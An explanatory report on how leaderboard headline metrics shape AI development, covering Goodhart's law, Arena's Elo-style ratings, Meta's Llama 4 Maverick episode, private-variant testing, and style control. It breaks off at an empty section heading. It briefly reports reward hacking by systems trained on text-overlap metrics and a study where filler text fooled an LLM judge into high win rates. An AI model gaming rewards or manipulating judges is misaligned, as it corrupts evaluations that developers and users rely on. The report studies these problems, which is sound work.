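# How leaderboard metrics shape what AI developers optimize for

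## What a headline metric is and how it can steer development

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks artificial intelligence (AI) models by their results on a test or in a vote. Most current leaderboards rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) divides these leaderboards into static ones, which score every model on a fixed set of questions called a benchmark, and arena ones, which collect votes from people who compare answers. The best-known arena leaderboard is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where users vote between answers from two unnamed models.

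The headline metric, or primary metric, is the number that determines a leaderboard's default order or leads a release announcement. Secondary metrics also appear in the table but don't determine its default order. The distinction matters when the metrics rank models differently, as in this invented example.

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 62% | 34% | $9 |
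| Birch | 55% | 12% | $14 |
| Cedar | 48% | 40% | $2 |

A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain by saying it does not know, so its accuracy and error rate need not add up to 100%. Alder has the highest accuracy. Birch has the lowest error rate because it abstains on a third of the questions. Cedar ranks first on cost, though it is worst on both other columns. Sorting the same nine numbers by a different column changes which company can announce that it came first and which companies have a reason to build their next model differently.

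The rewards for ranking first on a leaderboard include attention and investment, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that leaderboard rank also correlates with commercial adoption.

### Where a score enters development

Developers can use benchmark scores to settle many of the choices involved in building a language model, including the early choice of what text to train on. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the French research institute Inria chose training data for a family of French-English models. The team trained four small models, each on 50 billion tokens (word fragments) from a different candidate dataset. They then averaged each model's scores on five English benchmarks and kept the two datasets with the best results.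 The team had set out to avoid data that overspecializes models for benchmarks, but one of the two datasets they kept was FineWeb-Edu. According to earlier research they cite, much of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from a mix of topics close to that of the benchmarks.

Later in training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the people who choose the tasks "take inspiration from the evals" (the evaluations) because they want good results at release. He thought that this happened inadvertently. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote in a review of the year excerpted by hsu.cy (2025) that teams at the labs "inevitably construct environments" (practice tasks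 with automatic scoring) close to the benchmarks.

Training also produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and a developer must pick one to release. Suppose twenty checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each is scored on a 500-question test with independent errors. Chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the best of the twenty will score about 64% on average. This effect, called the winner's curse, occurs even when nobody cheats. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analyzes it on public leaderboards and estimates that halving the inflation in the winner's score takes roughly four times as many test tasks.

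The score can also influence the choice of test settings. Godey and colleagues ran each test on their chat-style models with and without chat formatting and reported the higher result, to avoid penalizing a model for a formatting mismatch. But the higher of two scores is never below either one, so comparing it with a single run reported elsewhere favors the model.

The announcement comes last, when the company decides which results to publish and which to put first. The model no longer changes at that point, but the prospect of the announcement can affect every earlier choice, as Sutskever's remark suggests.

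### Why a metric resembles a training reward

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that evaluation metrics and reward models do much the same job, since both grade generated text. People read a metric's grades, while developers use a reward model's grades in training. Metrics also tend to measure one narrow quality, whereas a reward model has to grade many kinds of task.

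Researchers have often used evaluation metrics as training objectives. They trained some early translation and summarization systems directly on metrics that counted the words an output shared with a reference text. The systems drifted toward clumsy language that scored well. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit flaws in the reward without learning the intended behavior.

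For mathematics and code, the metric used to grade a model can also be the reward used to train it. Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new training stage of 2025. In this training, an automatic check decides whether an answer passes, and the same kind of check can grade a benchmark. A lab that wants a higher benchmark score then needs only a supply of similar problems. Gehrmann recommends that the research fields studying metrics and rewards share methods without merging, partly because a few benchmarks could otherwise determine what everyone optimizes.

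### Three responses to a metric

A developer can get a better score by improving the model at what the test is meant to measure. The developer can also raise the test score without improving that ability, or leave the model unchanged and publish only the favorable results.

Godey and colleagues deliberately tried the test-only strategy by continuing to train their models on a mix that included benchmark test questions. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination. Their largest model scored 80% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, compared with 52% for the version trained without the test questions. Contamination made a mid-sized model's writing worse. Another language model, used as a judge, rated its story continuations about half a point lower on coherence, style and originality, though its grammar scores stayed about the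 same.

The contaminated mid-sized models also did better on some tests that the team had kept out of the training mix, so this isn't a clear case of scores rising without real improvement. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, accuracy rose from 39% to as much as 56%. Perhaps training on exams made the models better at exams in general, which is a real skill, though not one that many customers pay for. Either way, a gain on a second benchmark does not prove broad improvement.

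Developers can report results selectively without any extra training. Truong and colleagues cite the case of Meta, which reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Arena and published only the strongest.

### Goodhart's law and its limits

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version people usually quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

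*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the metric correlates imperfectly with the goal, so top scorers owe part of their position to error, as in the winner's curse. Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high scores arise under unusual conditions where the usual correlation no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the score without acting on what normally produces it. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with other goals exploits the metric.

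El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a simple model, M = G + ξ, in which the measured score M is the true quality G plus an independent error ξ. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is weak, meaning that expected quality still rises with the score, but by less. For example, if M and G have a correlation of 0.9, each extra point of score brings 0.81 points of expected quality, however high the score already is.

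If the error has a thicker tail than the quality, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous merit, the very highest scores come mostly from error, and choosing more strictly can lower expected quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for thick tails is to select no more narrowly than the top 14% of candidates when the correlation is 0.99. With normal errors and the same correlation, their approximation puts the limit at about the top one in 50 billion.

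*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a benign case in which optimizing the metric remains useful because quality has a thicker tail than error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that quality and error are independent, and finds that dependence does not change the kind of effect when both have light tails.

How seriously to take Goodhart's law therefore depends on the error, and these theorems do not show what kind of tail the error has on a particular leaderboard. They also describe selection from a given pool of candidates. Developers do select, for instance among checkpoints, but they also build new models to suit the metric, which can change the error itself.

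### How votes become a rating

Arena has no answer key, so its headline metric needs a different construction. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each competitor a rating and converts the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Suppose A leads B by 100 points. The exponent is then −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win about 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes between them. With a 10-point lead, the expected share is only 51.4%, and with a 400-point lead it is 91%. To produce the Arena score, software starts from the recorded votes and finds the ratings that make them most probable.

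Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding 50 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. A developer can therefore lose rank without changing its model if rivals improve. The basic formula uses only which model won, so a vote for a correct answer counts the same as a vote for a more attractive one.

### The claim and the evidence that could support it

It is not very controversial that leaderboards influence developers in some way. The claim under test is that headline metrics influence them more than secondary metrics do.

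*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that implies the claim. A benchmark designer publishes a score s = v·y, the sum of the results y weighted by v. A lab then divides its effort among activities, such as training on more text or on more worked examples, to raise the expected score at the least cost. Its best choice is a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv, where A is how much each activity improves each result and C describes the cost of effort. The lab's effort therefore depends on the weights, and if a secondary metric has a weight of zero, the lab gains nothing in this model from improving it for its own sake.

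A secondary metric may change even if developers weren't aiming at it, so a change doesn't prove that they were. The expected results are Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ, and the off-diagonal entries of M capture spillovers from one result to another. For example, training a model to reach the right answer in fewer steps could both raise accuracy and cut cost. Spillovers can also be harmful, as when a model guesses instead of abstaining, which increases both its accuracy and its errors.

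The theory is vulnerable because it assumes that the lab cares about one published sum. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models producers who value first place on several overlapping leaderboards, such as one restricted to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A model with no chance of placing first overall may therefore still be worth entering, and developers can differ in which ranking they treat as their headline metric.

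Theory is the weakest evidence here because it shows only what a lab would do if the assumptions fit. Developers' own statements are somewhat stronger. Sutskever and Karpathy know the industry, but their remarks are general and do not compare the influence of a headline metric with that of the metric in the next column. Training experiments offer better control. Godey and colleagues changed the training mix and measured the effect, which established that aiming at a benchmark can work, but not that companies do it.

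The most direct evidence that headline metrics steer development comes from comparing developers' choices before and after a metric changes, especially when a number moves from a side column to the top of the table. If headline metrics do steer development, developers' choices should shift toward improving that number after the move, and more than they shift toward improving numbers that stayed in side columns. Even then, something else that changed in the same months may have caused the shift.

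Even good data can be hard to interpret when the metric hasn't changed. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assembled Arena ratings for 422 models from March 2024 through September 2026. Among the 12 developers with enough releases to analyze, a 10-point larger gap to the leader in a category such as coding or math was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in that category. Developers may read the category ratings, which are secondary metrics, and fix their weaknesses, or weak areas may just be easier to improve. Raman and colleagues state that their results do not establish evaluation as the cause.

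### Three rival explanations

Customer demand could produce the same behavior. If buyers want cheap models, developers will cut costs even if no leaderboard sorts by cost. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers. Seven relied mainly on peers to choose a model, seven wanted leaderboards to show cost, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Eight academics do not represent the whole market, but their answers show how demand can form independently of the rankings. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the traffic they observed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. This could be because customers follow the ranking, or because customers and Arena's voters both respond to quality. But demand alone gives developers no reason to change course just when a leaderboard changes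 its default order.

Developers may also choose or influence the metrics. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models a firm that spends effort tilting a benchmark's weights toward its own strengths, and the return on that effort grows with the stakes attached to the score. One sign of this would be a company that was already strong on a measure before it helped make it prominent.

Finally, pass/fail rewards are cheap to train on. In another passage that Willison quoted, Karpathy explained the long reinforcement learning runs of 2025 by saying that they offered "high capability/$". If so, labs would train on mathematics and code because automatic checks make training economical, and benchmark designers would favor the same subjects because automatic checks make grading easy. Training and leaderboards would then resemble each other without either steering the other. That explains much less where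 developers pursue a headline metric that has no automatic check, such as the votes of human users.

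## Arena's vote score and the testing of private model variants

No program can compute an Arena score in advance, so a developer can only learn how users will vote on a new model by letting them vote on it. Arena has long allowed this before release. LMSYS (2024), the research group that built the site with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the terms in a policy first published in March 2024. A developer could enter an unreleased model under a false name, wait for its rating to settle, and receive the rating privately along with a sample of the votes. The developer could also withdraw the model, an option not available for models that were already public. Arena listed those models' ratings once they had settled, with at most a day's notice to the developer.

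A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that a developer tests on Arena. Private testing has legitimate uses, such as finding faults before customers do. It also lets a company test many versions and release the one voters like best, without disclosing the others. Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 drew attention to the practice, although people first noticed a simpler issue.

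### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. In the opening summary of its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena." That score put Meta second, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

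The experimental chat version of Maverick on Arena differed from the one people could download. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Arena listed it as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and that Meta's small print described it as optimized for conversationality. Testers soon noticed that the downloadable model behaved differently from the one on Arena, even with Meta's recommended instructions. When The Verge asked, Meta replied that it experimented with many kinds of versions and that the one on Arena was optimized for chat.

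Arena responded on April 8 by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. In an accompanying statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference." The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. Arena also added the ordinary Maverick to the voting, and by April 12 it ranked 32nd.

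The ordinary Maverick may have been a better model than its rank of 32nd suggests. The Decoder pointed out that the gaps between models were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people used for real work. But voters clearly liked the ordinary Maverick much less than the version whose score Meta had advertised.

It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. As heise online noted, no rule specifically forbade customized versions. However, the LMSYS policy restricted the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use through open weights, an API or a public service. If the experimental version was available only on Arena, it should not have been publicly ranked, and Arena was partly responsible for ranking it. Arena blamed Meta's interpretation of the policy and promised to update the rules.

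### What Meta admitted and what it denied

Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to hosting services that had not finished setting up the models. His denial did not address the accusation that Meta had tuned a model to Arena voters' tastes. A developer can do that without seeing any test questions, and Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak. The Arena result could therefore be misleading even if everything in Al-Dahle's denial was true.

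Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the developers had used different models for different benchmarks to raise the scores, according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. If that is right, the practice may have gone beyond Arena. But LeCun had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the original Llama, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts, and he was openly at odds with the company's new AI leadership. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta itself later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores, but it does not quote the admission.

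Public statements are enough to show, without an admission from Meta, that the company customized a version of Maverick for conversation and reported that version's Arena score when it announced a different one. Meta named the separate version in its announcement, and Arena described what Meta had tuned it for.

Meta's motive for customizing the model can only be inferred. Meta runs chat assistants in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, so it had a good commercial reason to build a chattier model even without Arena. It did not specify in its announcement which version ran in those apps. But customer demand does not explain why Meta advertised the chat version's score while releasing a different version. If it built the chat version for customers, it could have released that version or advertised the score of the one it did release.

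Arena already offered an alternative ranking with style control, which corrects for length and formatting, and there Meta's experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. Meta quoted the score from the default ranking. This only weakly supports the claim that headline metrics matter more than secondary ones, since any marketing department would quote the more flattering number. Meta also gave developers a different model from the one tuned for votes, so the headline metric's effect on what Meta shipped is much less clear than its effect on what Meta displayed.

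### The audit of private testing

At the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Llama 4 was part of a wider pattern. Their study covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They combined Arena's published battles with the leaderboard's revision history, prompts their own models had received, and about 5,800 battles they collected from the live site.

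The lead authors work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena, and their coauthors come from Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions. Singh and colleagues disclose this, and also that they began the study after submitting a model of their own and thinking that Arena showed it to users too rarely. That grievance is a reason to check their numbers closely, which Arena did.

To count private variants, the team asked anonymous models on the site who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if it kept naming that company. Between January and March 2025 they found 27 variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Amazon came third with seven, according to The Decoder. All of Meta's appeared in March, just before Llama 4. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images had another 16 from Meta. The team found none from academic laboratories.

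Singh and colleagues admit that the method is crude, because language models are sometimes wrong about who made them. The three-month collection period also included the run-up to a major Meta launch, so a different period might have put another company on top. But Meta's count would fall to Google's level only if the method were wrong about most of the 27 variants it attributed to Meta.

According to some accounts, including the one by Truong and colleagues, Meta published the strongest of its 27 variants. That goes beyond the evidence, since the team never saw the private scores. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports only that one provider tested 27 variants before making one model public in second place. Meta may have used some of the 27 to test training methods, without ever considering those variants for release. Still, a company that collected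 27 ratings would be unlikely to ignore them when choosing which version to enter.

The evidence about other companies is more circumstantial. An experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another experimental Gemini model regained first place a day later. Singh and colleagues infer that Google was probably testing several versions at once, since developing a new model takes longer than a week. That is plausible, but Google may equally have had a normal series of checkpoints and released the next one when it was ready or in response to OpenAI.

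LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the charge that private testing was an unstated privilege for a few large companies. Arena cited its public March 2024 policy and wrote that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as for labs like xAI and OpenAI.

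The policy had openly described anonymous testing, private results and withdrawal for more than a year, so calling it "unstated" is unfair to Arena. But it did not mention that developers could test dozens of versions of the same model in parallel. LMArena promised in the same reply to state explicitly that multiple variants were allowed, which suggests the policy had not been clear. Although the option was open to every developer, it was of little use to those who didn't know about it.

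### How much the best of many variants gains

How much could a company gain by testing 27 variants and picking the winner? It depends on whether the variants really differ.

Suppose first that they do not, so that all 27 would have the same rating if users voted forever. Each measured rating is then the true rating plus random error from a limited number of votes. If the error has a standard deviation of σ, the highest of N measured ratings will on average be too high by

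excess = σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws m is about 2.0. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants therefore gets a rating about 20 points too high.

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, and new votes dilute it. The last column of the table assumes that Arena pools the original votes with an equal number cast after the company made its choice.

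| Identical variants tested | Average excess of the best score | Excess after an equal number of fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 7.7 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

Fresh votes reduce the excess because the luck that made a variant win does not carry over to them. The excess is proportional to the test votes' share of the total, so once there are nine times as many fresh votes as test votes, 2 of the 20 points remain. But the error is largest at launch, when the company makes its announcement and journalists report the ranking.

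A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. On the Elo scale, n votes against evenly matched opponents, with no ties, give a standard error of roughly 347/√n, so 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. With 3,000 votes, the standard error falls to about 6.3 points, and the highest score among 50 variants would be about 14 points too high.

This is close to LMArena's own estimate of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties make the votes less noisy than the formula assumes, which may explain much of the difference.

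Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains, but their figures are not entirely consistent. A summary box in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation behind the 100-point figure only drew random scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked. The text accompanying the 50-point figure describes simulated battles and ratings fitted with the Bradley-Terry model, so the 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

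Even a 50-point gain is far more than noise can explain. Picking the best of twenty variants gains 50 points only if the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and random variation in a few thousand votes produces only a fraction of that. Most of the gain in the simulation must therefore come from real differences among the variants. Arena also objects in its note that the simulation mixes luck in the voting with differences that users would keep noticing.

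If the variants do differ, with a standard deviation of 15 points in their true ratings, and the voting error is still 10 points, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points. The best of 27 variants will then score about 36 points above the average. About 25 of those points are a real advantage with voters, and the other 11 are luck that would disappear if the variant were rated again on new votes.

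Singh and colleagues entered the same version of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that reads images, on Arena's live site twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each interval extended about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But the researchers' complaint was that a company allowed to keep the higher score could gain several places from such a gap.

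They also entered two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, each of which had done slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Assuming the usual 95% intervals, that gap is a little over two standard errors. This suggests that voters really did like one version more, though a single pair of models is limited evidence.

The disagreement is therefore less about statistics than about whether selecting for votes is bad. LMArena considered it a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. This is correct if "best" means the version that most users would prefer. But if voters are partly responding to length and formatting, or prefer a confident answer to a correct one they can't check, then selecting for votes also selects for length, formatting and confidence. Fresh votes don't fix this, because fresh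 voters have the same tastes. The Decoder reported that Karpathy also had doubts about those tastes. A Gemini model that led Arena by a wide margin had disappointed him in use, while Claude 3.5, one of his favorites, ranked much lower.

In an earlier reply on social media, Arena had described its safeguard against companies reporting only their highest test score: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was reasonably disappointed by this answer, since a company can still report its highest score by releasing the variant that got it. Willison asked for a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and the scores of those it did not release.

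### Votes and prompts as training data

A company that hosts its own models can also collect data by testing them on Arena, because it can keep the user prompts that the site sends them. Entering more variants brings in more prompts. Singh and colleagues found that their own share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the startup Reka never got above 3.3%. LMArena said that it deliberately shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and that the largest laboratories often have several of them.

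Arena and the researchers also disagreed about how much data had gone to open models. Arena accused the researchers of reporting 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from how the paper classifies models. It counts "fully open-source" models, with 8.9% of the data, separately from models that only have open weights, with 29.7%. Together they make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

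The data is more useful because users repeat some prompts. In the sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A company with one month's prompts can therefore predict some of what voters will ask the next month.

To see how much such data could help, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, varying the proportion of examples drawn from Arena battles while keeping the amount of training fixed. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that users had submitted to Arena. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

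| Arena share of the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112% in relative terms. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is not the same as Arena, because its questions are fixed and people don't vote on the answers. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's.

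That correlation describes models that developers built in many different ways, and it might not hold for a model trained on questions from the same source as the test. Goodhart's law describes this problem. Arena is right that nobody has shown a 112% gain on Arena itself. But the experiment does show that Arena data can make a model much better at answering Arena-like questions, at least as judged by GPT-4o, and the team got this result without tuning the recipe.

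Singh and colleagues read the slightly lower MMLU scores as a sign that the improvement was narrow. This is weak evidence because MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model picks up earlier in training, and a short round of fine-tuning would rarely raise or lower the score much.

The study contains no direct evidence that any particular company has trained on its Arena data. The team thinks it likely that some have, given the stakes. Doing so would have broken no rule, because the LMSYS policy offered data to developers specifically to help them improve their models.

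### Arena's rules and business since 2025

Arena changed its rules, but not in the way its critics most wanted. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every private variant's score, with no option to withdraw, and to limit developers to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena instead proposed that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the launch score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The rule it introduced on September 18, 2025 is broader but vaguer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that its developer tested anonymously now gets a "preliminary" tag on release, regardless of the number of variants, and keeps it until "enough" fresh votes arrive.

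The tag warns readers that luck may have inflated the score, which may therefore fall. Arena removes it once new votes have reduced the original error. Real differences between variants remain, as they should if Arena is right about what its votes measure. But the tag doesn't show how many versions the developer tested.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 30, 2026), also closes most of the gap that Llama 4 exposed. A developer can get a public score for a model that is available only on Arena, but must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released version. Meta's experimental Maverick could not have kept second place under these terms unless Meta had released it.

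The policy does not prohibit a company from keeping one model for chat and another for other work, as long as the public can use both. The Arena changelog lists five dated versions of an Amazon model called Nova Experimental Chat on the main text leaderboard between October 2025 and March 2026. The name alone is not enough to tell whether Amazon built them for Arena's voters or for its own customers.

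As Arena had promised, its policy now states that every developer may test multiple variants. Developers can still withdraw variants, and Arena ranks a variant only if its developer releases it. Arena also still shares users' conversations with developers to help them improve their models.

Arena also acted on a complaint about retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had practically stopped appearing in battles, though only 47 were officially listed as retired. Ratings for such models become outdated as users' questions change. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, and in July 2025 it improved a scheme that gives more weight to battles involving rarely shown models. The weighting makes the ratings fairer but does not even out the supply of data.

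Arena's finances have changed since 2024, when LMSYS, asked about conflicts of interest, said the project ran only on unconditional gifts of money and computing credits. Arena became a company in April 2025 and that September began selling a service called AI Evaluations. AI laboratories and other businesses pay for detailed analyses of how their models do with Arena's users. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that annualized sales of the service had reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Investors had valued the company at nearly $2 billion in January.

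Arena therefore ranks companies that are also its customers. This is an obvious conflict of interest, although it does not show that paying customers get better ranks. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that it competes "for the same dollar" as the firms that supply human feedback for training, which suggests that laboratories buy its analyses to build models as well as to evaluate them. But the analyses they buy include a detailed breakdown, and the revenue figures do not show how much of their interest is in the headline score rather than the detailed results.

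## Correcting Arena's score for length and formatting

In August 2024, Arena added a second ranking that used the same votes but applied style control, the correction for length and formatting. At first readers had to select this ranking, but by August 2025 it had apparently become the default.

Arena's corrected score began as a secondary metric and later became the headline metric, a change that comes close to a natural experiment. Researchers can apply both formulas to the same votes to separate the formula's effect on the ranks from any change in the models, but the effect on developers is much harder to find.

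### An earlier correction on AlpacaEval

The AlpacaEval leaderboard corrected for length before Arena did. It uses a language model to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its original headline metric was the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. Dubois and colleagues showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that a developer could change this rate without any training. A GPT-4 model won about 23% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and about 64% when told to be verbose.

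Their length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how much the judge favors longer answers, then predicts the result for answers of equal length. With this correction, the same two instructions produced win rates of about 42% and 52%. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) points out that the corrected rate also agreed better with Arena's ranking. Arena did not correct for length at the time, so the automatic judge had probably favored length even more than Arena's voters did.

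Developers could still game the corrected rate. Later in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that they had submitted the same meaningless answer to every question and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The answer contained text designed to confuse the judge about what it was grading. Human voters would hardly fall for that, but Arena's correction, like the length-controlled rate, can only remove the effect of features that somebody thought to measure.

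### How style control works

Arena computes its scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes with logistic regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a few terms to that model.

Style control adds four measurements of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each measurement enters the regression as a relative difference. For length, this is

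(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

If A's answer has 700 tokens and B's has 300, the difference divided by the total is 400/1,000, or 0.4. Dividing by the total makes the same gap count for more when the answers are short. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

The software then standardizes these differences, so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles. The full model is

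P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The β values are the models' ratings, the z values are the four standardized differences, and the γ values are the weights of the style features. The regression estimates β and γ together. A model's corrected score is its β, which estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its opponents'.

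LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. On the Elo scale, making an answer one standard deviation longer adds about 43 points, enough to win 56% of votes against an equally good model. The same difference in lists adds only about 5 points.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a raw lead of about 70 points. A's answers are one standard deviation longer than B's and have the same formatting. Style control attributes 43 of the 70 points to length, which leaves a lead of 27 points, equivalent to winning about 54% of votes.

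Length mattered most, but long answers also tend to contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists was 0.111. Including length cut that weight by almost three quarters, so much of the apparent preference for lists could be a preference for longer answers. Formatting explains little of the preference for length, whose weight fell only from 0.267 to 0.249 when LMSYS added formatting.

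The correction also changes a developer's incentives. If a developer makes its answers one standard deviation longer and voters favor the longer answers as much as they usually do, the raw score rises by 43 points but the corrected score stays the same. If voters are indifferent to the extra text, the corrected score falls by 43 points while the raw score doesn't change. Padding is therefore a bad strategy under the corrected score, though longer answers can still raise it if voters value the additions more than usual.

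### Which models moved in August 2024

Five models were tied for sixth place in the uncorrected ranking. Style control separated them widely.

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Corrected for length only | Corrected for formatting only | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
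| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, the small models from OpenAI and xAI, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change after the full correction. On the subset of hard prompts, Llama rose from fourth to third and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

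Length had the largest weight on average, but GPT-4o-mini lost more places when LMSYS corrected only for formatting than when it corrected only for length. The top model, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, stayed first under every version of the formula.

These changes came from the formula alone, since LMSYS used the same votes and answers throughout. They show that style could move a developer's model a dozen places, but not that OpenAI or xAI chose a style to please Arena's voters.

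### Tone and emojis

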